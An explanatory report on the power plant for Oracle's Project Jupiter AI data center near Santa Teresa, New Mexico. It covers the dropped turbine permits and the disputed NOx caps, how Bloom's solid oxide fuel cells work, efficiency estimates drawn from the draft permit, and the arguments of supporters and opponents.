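# Bloom Energy Fuel Cells for Oracle's Project Jupiter Data Center in New Mexico

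## The campus, the companies and the change from turbines to fuel cells

Project Jupiter is an AI data center campus under construction in the desert near Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, close to the borders with Texas and Mexico. The campus will have its own natural gas power plant. Until the spring of 2026, the developers planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators. On April 27, 2026, the software and cloud company Oracle (2026) and the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets announced that the plant would instead use up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from the Californian manufacturer Bloom Energy. The fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

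The two companies promised that one plant would supply all of the campus's power, that nitrogen oxide emissions would be about 92% lower than with the turbines, and that water use would be "negligible." They also promised that Oracle would pay all energy costs, so that the project would not raise residents' electricity rates or destabilize the local grid. They repeated earlier commitments: $360 million for schools, infrastructure and local services, $50 million for local water systems, 4,000 construction jobs and 1,500 permanent jobs.

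### Who does what

Oracle is the tenant and will run the data centers. Much of the computing is for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* describes four planned data centers "supporting computing capacity for OpenAI." The campus is part of Stargate, the $500 billion national building program that OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and President Trump launched. According to Paterson's *The Santa Teresa Data Center*, the promoters mentioned none of those names at their public meetings before the county's main vote on the project.

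The developer is BorderPlex, whose leaders include Alicia Keyes, once New Mexico's cabinet secretary for economic development. It works through affiliates, and the names change from one filing to the next. Acoma LLC, which has the same Austin street address as BorderPlex, applied for the turbine permits. Yucca Growth Infrastructure (YGI) applied for the fuel-cell permit and would own the plant, while Bloom would make and operate the fuel cells. Both applicants belong to the same corporate family. Acoma, LLC (2025) named YGI as its parent company in one of the turbine applications, and the New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), the staff analysis behind the draft fuel-cell permit, identifies BorderPlex as YGI's parent company.

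The New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) decides on the air permit. Its analysis lists "associated companies," including the local utility El Paso Electric, four entities named Red Chiles A to D, and STACK Infrastructure, a data center developer. The list gives no role for STACK, which has no part in the April 27 announcement.

### The site and the county's bonds

The construction site is off New Mexico Highway 136, about 3.6 miles from the houses of Santa Teresa and near the port of entry from Mexico. The builders, Clayco of St. Louis and Kiewit, told the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would disturb 600 acres between October 2025 and the end of 2027. Their environmental consultants put the project area at 789 acres. Paterson notes that the site overlooks the west side of El Paso, the city of Sunland Park and Anapra, a neighborhood of Ciudad Juárez. All of these places share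 an air basin that already had poor air quality before anyone proposed a data center.

On September 19, 2025, the Doña Ana County Commission approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project, though the companies need not spend all of it. An industrial revenue bond is mostly a tax device. The county issues the bonds and takes title to the property and equipment, the company leases everything back, and the lease payments cover the debt. Often the company or an affiliate buys the bonds itself. New Mexico's County Industrial Revenue Bond Act makes such bonds limited obligations, so bondholders can be repaid only from project revenue and have no claim on the county's taxes or general credit. KANW's *Data center Project Jupiter’s greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM’s largest cities* calls the bonds "government-backed," which wrongly suggests that taxpayers guarantee them.

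While Doña Ana County holds title, the company owes no ordinary property tax on buildings and computers that may be very expensive. The county instead receives $360 million in direct payments from the project for schools and services. Because of the title arrangement, Acoma's turbine applications also listed the county as the owner of the power plants. When the Albuquerque Journal asked whether the county had known about those applications and their projected emissions, a county spokesperson did not answer.

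In October 2025 two residents and a local nonprofit sued over the vote, arguing that the commissioners had acted on an incomplete application. The nonprofit later dropped out. Derrick Pacheco of Las Cruces filed another suit, arguing that the project should have gone through the Planning and Zoning Commission before the commissioners approved it. The county asked judges to dismiss both cases.

### Units and terms

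Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A machine running at 1 MW for an hour produces one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. Installed capacity is the most power the equipment can produce at once. If 2.45 GW of fuel cells ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would produce about 21.5 million MWh.

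The campus will not draw the plant's full 2.45 GW. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, Robin (2026) wrote for Oracle that the plant has "substantial redundancy" for worst cases and that "our project doesn't need all of it."

A microgrid is a local power system that can supply its users without the public grid. Power is "behind the meter" when a customer generates it on its own side of the utility connection instead of buying it from the utility. Project Jupiter's plant fits both descriptions, apart from a small planned connection between the campus and the grid. Robin describes a single "residential-scale" substation that would mainly supply an office building and help start and test equipment. It could also provide limited backup in an emergency.

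NOx means nitrogen oxides, gases that form when a hot flame makes the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine. They irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. PM2.5 means airborne particles of 2.5 micrometers or less, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, measures greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so a ton of methane counts as many tons of CO2e.

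Permits limit emissions in tons per year (tpy). These are US short tons of 2,000 pounds, about 9% lighter than the metric tons used in most climate statistics. KANW mixed the two units when it compared the Project Jupiter turbine plan's 14 million tons of greenhouse gases with the 6.7 million metric tons that Albuquerque and Las Cruces emit together. The turbines would have emitted 12.7 million metric tons, a little under twice as much as the state's two largest cities.

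### The turbine plan

Acoma's two applications, one for a "west microgrid" and one for an "east microgrid," reached NMED on November 17, 2025. Together they proposed 41 simple-cycle gas turbines. A simple-cycle turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the expanding exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. It does not recover the leftover heat to make more power.

The applications were for about 2.8 GW, which came as a surprise because developers had spoken before the September vote of 700 to 900 MW in a first phase and at most 1 GW. Stephen Fischmann, a former member of the state's utility commission, told the Albuquerque Journal that each data center needs roughly 700 MW and that the developers had asked for permission to power all four at once. The greenhouse gas estimate was over 14 million tons per year. Climate advocates at first took figures that high for typing errors,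 according to *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power* (Bowling, 2026).

Acoma proposed to limit NOx emissions to 248.9 tons per year (tpy) at the east plant and 249.97 tpy at the west plant. A plant of this kind that can emit 250 tpy or more of a regulated pollutant is a "major source" under the federal Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) program. Its owner must install the best available controls and go through a longer review. In New Mexico, the department has 180 days to decide on a PSD permit, compared with 90 days for a smaller source.

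A plant can stay under the 250-ton threshold if its equipment is too small or too clean to reach it, or if its owner accepts a legally binding cap below what the equipment could emit. Regulators call a plant with such a cap a "synthetic minor" source, and both of Acoma's plants were in this category. In the New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025), dated December 17, reviewer Julia Kuhn noted that the west plant could emit up to 388 tpy of NOx and called a cap less than one ton below the threshold "not practically enforceable." Her colleague Abra Ziegler reached the same conclusion about the east plant, which could emit 521 tpy, in the department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025). Both told Acoma to propose a lower cap or apply for a PSD permit. They also asked Acoma to redo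 its turbine estimates, which it had reduced by as much as 10%, arguing that the turbines would not all run at full output.

Acoma lowered its caps by about five tons at the west plant and four at the east. On January 22, 2026, NMED ruled both applications complete and announced a preliminary intent to issue both permits by April 22. The notices, in the New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2026) for the west plant and the New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026) for the east, contain these figures beside the earlier ones:

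| Tons per year | West | East | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx the equipment could emit | 388 | 521 | 909 |
| NOx cap, November 2025 | 249.97 | 248.9 | 498.87 |
| NOx cap, January 2026 | 245.0 | 245.0 | 490.0 |
| PM2.5, January 2026 | 245 | 189.4 | 434.4 |
| Sulfur dioxide, January 2026 | 95.0 | 106.1 | 201.1 |

It is unclear why 245 tons was enforceable if 249.97 was not, and the January letters contain no explanation. The sulfur dioxide figures changed much more. In the November applications, they totaled about 59 tons per year for both plants. NMED then asked for proof of the gas's sulfur content, and the January total was more than three times as high.

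The January notices also leave the number of turbines unclear. They list 34 General Electric and 20 Mitsubishi units for the west plant, and seven Siemens turbines of one model and two of a larger one for the east plant, for a total of 63. The 34 General Electric and seven smaller Siemens units add up to 41 turbines and 2.83 GW, which matches earlier press reports. The other 22 were probably alternatives, since Ziegler's December letter mentions two "configurations" for the east plant, but neither notice confirms this.

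The January caps are also the baseline for the promised 92% cut. Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) measures the cut against "the project's January air permit application." The New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10883* (2026) estimates the fuel-cell plant's NOx at 37.2 tpy, which is 92.4% below the January figure of 490 tpy and consistent with the promise. Both NOx figures are estimates for plants that had not been built.

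### One plant or two?

Environmental lawyers accused the developers of splitting one power plant in two to avoid federal review. "They're just trying to avoid regulation, or at least that's the result of this," Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity told the Albuquerque Journal. Cox had seen the same practice in Texas. Maslyn Locke of the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, who represents residents in the suit over the bonds, doubted that the plants could stay under such tight caps, because everything would have "to go 100% perfectly."

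BorderPlex answered that it had chosen the layout for engineering reasons. Large AI clusters need their buildings very close together, it said, which left room for the power equipment only in two places about 1.25 miles apart. In correspondence attached to the applications, NMED's Air Quality Bureau had already treated the microgrids as separate sources because they would stand on parcels that do not touch, even though both would power the same campus.

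Whether that was right depends on a three-part test. According to the New Mexico Environment Department, regulators count facilities as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are under common control, and sit on "contiguous or adjacent" land. Two gas plants that one company proposed for one customer plainly meet the first two conditions, so the remaining question was whether they were "adjacent," a looser term than "contiguous." David Baake, an environmental attorney, argued in the Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *1,500 New Mexicans Agree* that nobody could "with a straight face" call the plants unrelated just because they were on opposite sides of a highway, when the project's own website described a single power plant.

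Baake expected that a single application would force the developers to reach the "lowest achievable emission rate" and to buy offsets for smog-forming pollution. This was less certain, because those requirements come from the rules for areas that fail the federal ozone standard. An area around Sunland Park fails it, but the east plant's site lies outside that area, so the outcome would have depended largely on whether modeling showed the pollution reaching the area.

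The critics had the stronger argument on the numbers. BorderPlex's reply explains the two locations but not the two caps, each of which Acoma set about a ton or less below the threshold without an engineering need to do so. Without a cap, either plant could have exceeded 250 tpy. As a single source, the two plants would have had to stay under 250 tpy combined to avoid federal review, so splitting them roughly doubled the NOx the project could emit without that review.

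### How the turbine plan ended

Oracle was still defending the turbines on March 2, 2026, when it wrote to the state's Environmental Improvement Board to urge approval of both permits (Oracle, 2026). It argued that emissions would rise gradually, reaching the levels in the applications when the last building was complete, about 18 months after the first. Even then, it said, actual emissions would be lower than estimated because the applications assumed peak demand all year. Oracle offered to fund projects that would remove at least 100 tons of NOx in New Mexico or the surrounding airshed, and planned to add "solar power and/or fuel cells" by the end of 2029.

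The letter lists fuel cells among the sources of "renewable, carbon-free energy." Eight weeks later, the company announced fuel cells that run on natural gas. The public notice for them, which Bowling reported on the day of the announcement, put their greenhouse gas emissions at an estimated 10 million tons per year, nearly 30% less than the turbines would have emitted.

It is unclear when the turbine applications were withdrawn. The New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) ruled them complete in January 2026, so Wyoming Public Media (2026) cannot be right that the developers withdrew them "late last year," meaning 2025. NMED also records that an application from Oracle America was withdrawn on March 19, 2026, but that application has its own number in the state's system, separate from both of Acoma's. On March 23, James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, still treated the east plant's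 application as active. In *Air Quality Permit Application No. NSR 10732* (Kenney, 2026), he moved the deadline for a decision from April 22 to July 21, citing 7,155 public comments, the complexity of the case, and word that the applicant meant to modify its request "imminently."

The application that Oracle America withdrew on March 19 was therefore not one of the turbine applications. The state's analysis does not describe what it proposed. The application's file number falls between those of Acoma's November applications and YGI's April one, which suggests that Oracle opened it during the winter.

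The turbine plan probably ended on April 27. ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Oracle withdrew the pending gas-plant applications that day. The timing fits, because NMED received YGI's fuel-cell application the same day, for a site with the same coordinates as the east microgrid. The public hearing on the turbines never took place, although a month before the withdrawal an Acoma spokesperson had said that the company welcomed one and was confident of meeting the requirements, according to *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (Prokop, 2026).

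The developers' reasons for changing course are less clear than the timing. Robin wrote that the change "shows we're listening," and Fierce Network's *Oracle does damage control after New Mexico data center backlash* likewise attributes it to objections from residents and local leaders over emissions and water. Before the change, an anonymous out-of-state group had paid for a large advertising campaign to win public support for the gas plant, and in April the State Ethics Commission announced a lawsuit against the group under the lobbying law.

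Business Insider's account, as relayed by ConstructConnect, puts more emphasis on problems with the gas pipeline. The State Land Office had refused five applications connected with the project, including rights-of-way for the pipeline, and federal energy regulators had objected that the pipeline developer's April filing lacked historic-preservation documents. These obstacles do not explain the choice of fuel cells very well, because fuel cells also need a gas supply. The air permit seems a likelier motive. The whole plant's estimated NOx emissions of 37.2 tpy fit easily within one application, which removes the dispute over splitting the plant between applications. This is an inference from the figures, and Oracle's own account does not mention it.

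### Events to April 27, 2026

- **September 19, 2025:** Doña Ana County commissioners approve up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds.
- **November 17, 2025:** NMED receives Acoma's applications for the east and west turbine plants.
- **December 17, 2025:** NMED rules both applications incomplete and objects to the NOx caps.
- **January 22, 2026:** NMED rules both complete, with caps of 245 tpy each.
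- **March 2, 2026:** Oracle urges the state to approve the turbine permits.
- **March 19, 2026:** Oracle America's separate application, of unknown content, is withdrawn.
- **March 23–24, 2026:** Kenney extends the deadline to July 21 and approves a public hearing.
- **April 27, 2026:** Oracle and BorderPlex announce the fuel cells, YGI applies for a permit to install them, and Oracle reportedly withdraws the turbine applications.

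## How the fuel-cell plant would work

Like a battery, a fuel cell makes electricity from a reaction between two substances separated by a barrier. A battery runs down because it contains a fixed supply of both, but a fuel cell keeps working as long as fuel flows past one side of the barrier and air past the other. In the solid oxide fuel cells that Bloom would install at Project Jupiter, the fuel is natural gas and the barrier is a thin ceramic layer that works only at 700 to 900 degrees Celsius.

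### Removing the sulfur

The gas would arrive by pipeline with a little sulfur in it, partly because gas companies add strong-smelling sulfur compounds so that people notice leaks. According to Oracle's *Setting the Record Straight on Fuel Cells and Toxic Chemicals* (2026), the plant must filter out these odorants before the gas reaches the fuel cells, to protect the equipment. In most solid oxide cells, nickel on the fuel side speeds up the reactions. Sulfur sticks to the nickel and stops it from working.

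About 95 desulfurization skids, units mounted on steel frames, would filter sulfur from the gas. Each has two vessels of adsorbent, a material that captures sulfur on its surface. Yucca Growth Infrastructure's *Startup, Shutdown, and Maintenance Emissions (SSM)* (2026), part of the company's permit application, describes a "lead/lag" arrangement in which the gas passes through the lead vessel first and the lag vessel catches any sulfur that gets past it. Workers would replace the adsorbent about every two years and dispose of the spent material.

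The draft permit, the New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), would require all the gas to go through the skids and would limit the sulfur in the fuel to 0.75 grains per 100 cubic feet, or about 13 parts per million. The Transwestern pipeline's tariff, which YGI submitted with its application, already sets the same maximum. Gas at that maximum would carry about 73 tons of sulfur into the plant each year, enough to make about 147 tons of sulfur dioxide. The permit would allow the plant to emit only about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, so the skids would have to remove more than 99.9% of the sulfur in such gas. The operator would have to test the cleaned gas at only 5% of the skids each year, in rotation, so testing all 95 would take 19 years at five skids a year.

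Workers have to purge a skid's vessels when they start it up or change its filter material, which releases some natural gas. Yucca Growth Infrastructure calculated that starting up all 95 skids would release 780,900 cubic feet (95 skids, two vessels each, three purges per vessel, 1,370 cubic feet per purge). The draft permit offers two ways to monitor these releases. One appears to contain an error, because it attributes the full 780,900 cubic feet to a single skid, when the correct figure is 8,220. An operator who used that formula would appear to exceed the annual limit on vented organic compounds after starting up the second skid. The other method counts purges, and its maximum of 570 start-up purges a year matches Yucca's calculation.

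### Inside the cell

Each cell has three layers, with a solid ceramic barrier called the electrolyte in the middle. Inks coated on its two faces form the anode on the fuel side and the cathode on the air side. According to the New Mexico Environment Department's analysis of the application, the cells need no precious metals, corrosive acids or molten materials.

Natural gas is mostly methane, CH₄, which reacts poorly in a fuel cell as it is. The system therefore mixes it with steam, and on the hot anode the two form hydrogen and carbon monoxide:

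CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Engineers call this steam reforming. Many other fuel-cell systems reform the gas in a separate heated reactor. Bloom's cells do it on the anode itself, which is why the permit documents use the term "direct internal reforming." The reaction absorbs heat, and the cells produce more heat than they need, so the arrangement puts some of their waste heat to use. Part of the carbon monoxide then reacts with more steam:

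CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

Reforming produces a mixture of hydrogen, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and steam, not the "pure hydrogen" described in the department's analysis. The cell can also use the carbon monoxide as fuel.

On the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons at the cathode and become oxygen ions, which are oxygen atoms with two extra electrons:

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The hot ceramic lets these ions through but blocks electrons and gas molecules. When the ions reach the anode, they combine with the fuel and release their extra electrons:

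H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

The electrons cannot go back through the ceramic. They return to the cathode through an outside circuit, and that flow is the electric current. Every molecule of methane that reacts completely sends eight electrons around the circuit. Adding all the steps together gives the same equation as for burning methane in air:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

The reactions at the anode make more water than reforming consumes, so the system can recycle part of it as steam. Yucca Growth Infrastructure therefore expects the cells to need outside water only at start-up, although Robin, writing for Oracle, says they also need it for limited maintenance. The water that isn't recycled leaves as vapor in the spent fuel gas. Once dried, that gas is about 95% carbon dioxide, because the nitrogen in the air stays on the other side of the ceramic.

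### Why there is little NOx but plenty of carbon dioxide

Because nitrogen molecules are very stable, NOx forms quickly only above roughly 1,300 to 1,500 degrees Celsius, and the rate rises steeply with further heating. A gas turbine has to burn fuel in air at such temperatures, so its designers can reduce NOx but not eliminate it. A solid oxide cell runs hundreds of degrees cooler, and most of its fuel reacts on the side of the ceramic where there is almost no nitrogen.

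The plant would still emit some NOx. Bloom Energy's February data sheet (2026) for the Energy Server 6.5, the model in the draft permit, lists 0.003 pounds per MWh. A likely source is fuel that passes through the cells without reacting, which solid oxide systems generally oxidize in a small burner or over a catalyst. Bloom markets its clusters as non-combustion technology, but New Mexico applies its smoke rule to them because the rule's definition of "stationary combustion equipment" covers any fixed device that oxidizes a gas.

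Carbon dioxide is different because it comes from the fuel itself. Each methane molecule contains one carbon atom, which ends up in one molecule of carbon dioxide whether the methane burns or reacts in a cell. A ton of methane therefore makes 2.75 tons of carbon dioxide in both cases, and a natural gas fuel cell can cut carbon dioxide only by making more electricity from each cubic foot of gas. A US Department of Energy report quoted by NETL, one of the department's laboratories, says fuel cells produce electricity "without combustion or emissions," which can be true of cells that run on pure hydrogen but not of cells that run on natural gas. *Progress and outlook of solid oxide fuel cell technology* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the more accurate term "low-emission."

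### From a single cell to 2,462 megawatts

A single cell produces about 25 watts, according to Bloom Energy's *A Primer to Understanding Fuel Cell Power Module Life*. Bloom builds a fuel-cell stack by alternating cells with metal or ceramic plates called interconnects, which carry current from one cell to the next. Several stacks go into a power module, a cabinet that produces direct current.

The 325 kW Energy Server combines six power modules with a fuel processing module, which distributes the gas, and an inverter module, which turns direct current into the alternating current that buildings use (Bloom Energy, 2025). The unit is about 29 feet long, 4 feet wide and 8 feet high and weighs more than 14 tons. Most of the Energy Servers at Project Jupiter would be this model, and a minority would produce 260 kW.

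A cluster is a group of Energy Servers that share one exhaust stack (a chimney, not a stack of cells). The draft permit would allow 2,275 clusters with a total capacity of 2,462 MW, slightly more than the 2.45 GW the companies announced in April. The permit documents also mention one level above the cluster, called an "inverter group" or "platform," but don't give its size.

| Level | Output of one | Number in the plant |
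|---|---|---|
| Cell | about 25 watts | about 100 million |
| Power module | about 54 kW | about 45,000 |
| Energy Server | 325 kW or 260 kW | about 7,600 to 8,400 |
| Cluster | 1.08 MW on average | 2,275 |
| Whole plant | 2,462 MW | 1 |

Only the server sizes, the number of clusters and the total capacity come from the draft permit. The other figures come from dividing the total capacity by Bloom's unit sizes, and the range for Energy Servers depends on how many are the smaller model. The cell count is rough. The New Mexico Environment Department's analysis refers to "hundreds" of cells in a module, but a 54 kW module would need about 2,200 cells of 25 watts each.

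The exhaust stacks must be at least 30 feet high. The New Mexico Environment Department's air modelers assumed that each would be 8.2 feet across and release exhaust at 350 degrees Fahrenheit (*Modeling Review Report*, 2026). The corner coordinates in the draft permit enclose about 300 acres. Placed side by side, the Energy Servers would cover about 22 acres, and the rest of the site has to hold the desulfurization skids, pipes, electrical equipment and space for maintenance crews.

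The turbine plan had 41 machines, and the failure of one would have cut the campus's power supply by tens of megawatts at once. The failure of one Energy Server would remove about one part in 7,500 of the plant's capacity, but the operator would have thousands of units to monitor, each with its own sensors. The draft permit would require automatic controls that shut down and isolate any unit whose pressure or temperature goes out of range.

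### How efficient the plant would be

The draft permit would cap the plant's output at 21,567,164 MWh a year. The plant would produce that much by running at its full 2,462 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year, so this cap would not restrict its operation.

A second cap limits the gas to 136,782 million cubic feet a year, or about 375 million cubic feet a day. Together the two caps show how efficient the applicant expects the plant to be. One MWh contains 3.412 million British thermal units (Btu), and a cubic foot of ordinary pipeline gas contains about 1,030 Btu:

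136,782,000,000 cubic feet ÷ 21,567,164 MWh ≈ 6,340 cubic feet per MWh

6,340 cubic feet × 1,030 Btu ≈ 6.53 million Btu per MWh

3.412 ÷ 6.53 ≈ 52%

The plant would thus turn about 52% of the gas's energy into electricity and the rest into heat. The efficiency depends on the energy content of the gas, which can range from 970 to 1,110 Btu per cubic foot under the Transwestern tariff. It would be about 55% at the low end of that range and 48% at the high end.

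Bloom Energy's data sheet gives an electrical efficiency of 65% to 53%, based on the gas's lower heating value, which excludes the heat in the exhaust's water vapor. The permit's 52% uses the higher heating value, which includes that heat. For natural gas, the choice changes the result by about 11%. The data sheet also gives the heat rate, the fuel needed for each kilowatt-hour, as 5,811 to 7,127 Btu on the higher basis. This corresponds to an efficiency of 59% to 48%, so the permit's figure falls near the middle of Bloom's range.

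The greenhouse gas estimate in the draft permit implies a somewhat lower efficiency. The estimate is 8.82 million tons a year, or 818 pounds per MWh at full output. Natural gas yields about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the plant would use about 7.0 million Btu per MWh, an efficiency of 49%. The two results would agree if the gas contained about 1,100 Btu per cubic foot, near the top of the pipeline's range. Bloom Energy's brochure gives an average lifetime efficiency of 54% without stating the basis. If Bloom used the lower heating value, as in its data sheet, 54% is equivalent to 49% on the higher heating value, which matches the permit estimate. YGI therefore probably based its estimate on the cells' average lifetime efficiency rather than their efficiency when new.

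The fuel cells would be much more efficient than the turbines in the first plan. Acoma's estimate of about 14 million tons of greenhouse gases from 2.83 GW implies that the turbines would be about 35% efficient if they ran at full output all year. Simple-cycle turbines typically reach 35% to 40% on the higher basis. At 35%, the turbines would need roughly 40% to 50% more gas than a fuel-cell plant at 49% to 52% to produce the same electricity.

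A combined-cycle plant is a much closer competitor. It uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. A large new combined-cycle plant converts about 53% to 55% of the gas's energy into electricity. Bloom's cells would use about as much fuel per unit of electricity as such a plant when they were fairly new, and somewhat more later. Bloom Energy's *How Bloom Reduces Emissions* compares the cells with the average US gas plant, which emits 970 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh against 679 to 833 for the fuel cells. That is an easier benchmark because the average includes many old and inefficient plants.

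| | Btu of gas per kWh | Efficiency, higher heating value |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom data sheet, best figure | 5,811 | 59% |
| Large new combined-cycle plant | about 6,300 | about 54% |
| Draft permit's caps, with 1,030-Btu gas | about 6,530 | 52% |
| Draft permit's greenhouse gas estimate | about 7,000 | 49% |
| Bloom data sheet, worst figure | 7,127 | 48% |
| Acoma's turbines | about 9,650 | about 35% |

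Bloom also advertises a total efficiency above 90%, but reaching that requires a customer who can use the exhaust heat. YGI's description of the plant mentions heat recovery only for making the cells' own steam. At full output, the plant would release about as much energy in heat as it produces in electricity.

### Aging and replacement

Fuel cells wear out gradually. The cells, the interconnects and the contact surfaces between them all resist the flow of ions and electrons. This resistance grows over time, which Bloom Energy's primer identifies as a key cause of declining efficiency. As resistance rises, a cell delivers its current at a lower voltage, and the lost energy becomes heat.

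A simple formula connects voltage and efficiency. If a methane cell turned all of its fuel's energy into electricity (on the lower basis), it would run at about 1.04 volts. The efficiency of a real system is roughly:

(cell voltage ÷ 1.04) × share of the fuel that reacts × share of the power left after inverters and fans

A drop of 0.15 volts in cell voltage is enough to explain almost the whole efficiency range on Bloom's data sheet. In an illustrative case, with values that are not Bloom's, a cell runs at 0.85 volts and uses 85% of its fuel, and the system keeps 93.5% of its power. The efficiency is then 65%, the top of Bloom's range. If the voltage drops to 0.70 and nothing else changes, the efficiency falls to between 53% and 54%, close to the bottom. At the lower end of the range, an Energy Server needs 23% more gas to produce the same electricity than at the upper end.

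Replacing a module restores the lost efficiency. The application assumes that workers will replace each one about every five years by "hot swap," while the rest of the system keeps running. With about 45,000 modules, that would mean about 9,000 replacements a year, or 25 a day. The work would probably be less evenly spread at first, because modules that start up at the same time will need replacing at about the same time.

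Sources disagree about how well Bloom's fuel cells keep their efficiency in the field. An earlier data sheet from Bloom Energy (2023) supports the 65% figure with a performance test under PTC 50, the fuel-cell test code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. However, 65% is the top of the range, and such a test does not establish how a system will perform after several years. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* reports consistently low efficiency and output at Bloom sites. A part-owner of a project in New York told Hunterbrook that Bloom had paid a multimillion-dollar penalty after missing a guarantee. But another customer confirmed that Bloom was meeting its contract, and an operator in California called the project "fairly reliable" but would not buy more because of the price. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund that trades on some of its reporting,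 so it may have a financial interest in the conclusion. Its criticism is still relevant because efficiency over several years matters more to Project Jupiter than efficiency on the first day.

Poor efficiency could also cause the plant to reach its fuel cap before its electricity limit. If the whole plant ran at the bottom of Bloom's efficiency range on gas containing 1,030 Btu per cubic foot, it would use up its annual gas allowance after producing about 92% of the permitted electricity, an average of about 2,260 MW over the year. That might still be enough, given the plant's spare capacity.

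### Following the computers' demand

AI computing is hard for a power plant to supply because its demand changes quickly. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so a whole building's demand can drop and recover within seconds. On a large grid, other customers and the momentum of heavy spinning generators soften these swings. Project Jupiter's microgrid would have few other customers and no spinning generators, and its one small substation could not absorb swings of hundreds of megawatts.

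A fuel cell's electrical output can change almost instantly, but blowers and valves need time to deliver more gas and air, and the temperature needs time to settle. If the current rises faster than the fuel supply, parts of the anode run short of fuel, and oxygen ions start to react with the anode's nickel, which can damage the cell. A sudden drop in demand leaves unused fuel in the system and changes how much heat the cells give off. According to the New Mexico Environment Department's analysis, the cells need precise flows of fuel and air, and strict temperature control to prevent cracking.

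Engineers usually handle changes in power demand by running the cells below full output, with some fuel to spare, and by using batteries or capacitors to cover the first seconds. The plant's spare capacity would help. If the campus drew 1.8 GW, for example, the average Energy Server would run at 73% of its rating and have room to increase its output. Running below full output also improves efficiency, up to a point, because it reduces losses from resistance.

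Bloom Energy offers an off-grid "load-following" version of the Energy Server that adjusts its output to the site's demand. Its brochure gives no figure for how quickly the output can change or by how much, so it is unclear whether the system can handle the hardest part of the problem, which is following the demand of an AI training run from one second to the next. A system that can follow a hospital's demand over several minutes might be too slow for this.

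The draft permit would allow only fuel cells to generate power at the plant, including all backup power. The New Mexico Environment Department's analysis explicitly applies this restriction to load spikes and rules out temporary generators. Batteries and capacitors store electricity without emitting anything, so an air permit has little reason to forbid them, but the draft's wording is broad: it "does not authorize any other equipment at the facility to provide power." The developers could avoid the question of whether storage is allowed by installing it inside the data centers, which the permit doesn't cover, or by programming the chips to change their power use more gradually. Neither the permit nor the analysis mentions these solutions. The analysis does list "electronic loads," which could absorb surplus power when demand drops, but only among the fuel cells' auxiliary equipment.

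## What supporters and opponents argue

Oracle and its critics broadly agree about how the fuel cells work. Earthworks, an environmental group that opposes the plant, accepts in *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (2026) that they work without combustion. The two sides disagree about whether New Mexico should accept such a plant, and on what terms.

### The case for the campus

Supporters argue that the data center campus would meet long-standing needs in southern New Mexico. Governments have spent public money for decades trying to build an economy around the border crossing at Santa Teresa. When Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham signed a memorandum with BorderPlex in February 2025, Davin Lopez, who leads the local agency that recruits employers, called the campus "a game-changer for Santa Teresa." He said in a release from the New Mexico Economic Development Department (2025) that jobs, infrastructure,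 clean water and reliable power had been at the top of the agency's list for years. The local journalist Heath Haussamen (2025), who criticized the county's haste, wrote in *Developer must guarantee Project Jupiter's rosy promises* that the campus could make the state less dependent on oil and gas.

Oracle makes its fullest case for the project's benefits in its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), filed on July 2 in support of the air permit. It estimates that construction would add $384 million a year to the county's economy and that the finished campus would produce $113 million a year in direct output. Local unions would fill many of the roughly 4,000 construction jobs. In September 2026, Oracle said that nearly 1,000 New Mexico residents were working on the site and that the project had already generated nearly $100 million in state and local tax revenue. A month later,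 the company said it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in the state (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*).

Supporters also argue that neighbors would not pay for the power plant or its electricity, because Oracle would cover both. They add that the fuel cells and cooling system would use non-potable well water from an existing rights holder, so the project would use public drinking water only for kitchens and restrooms. Robin argues that other electricity customers might benefit, because Oracle would like to send the plant's surplus power to the regional grid.

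Residents have told Oracle that its story keeps changing and asked why they should believe it now. Robin calls that "a fair question" and says the changes show a company responding to objections. Besides the 92% cut in nitrogen oxides, Oracle expects the switch from turbines to lower particulate matter by 83%, carbon monoxide by 67%, volatile organic compounds by 38% and carbon dioxide by 21%. On October 16, 2026, Oracle and YGI proposed another revision. According to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, this revision resulted from NMED's technical questions and public comments, and would lower permitted greenhouse gas emissions by more than 3 million tons a year. On this view, the permit process has worked, because each version of the plant would pollute less than the one before.

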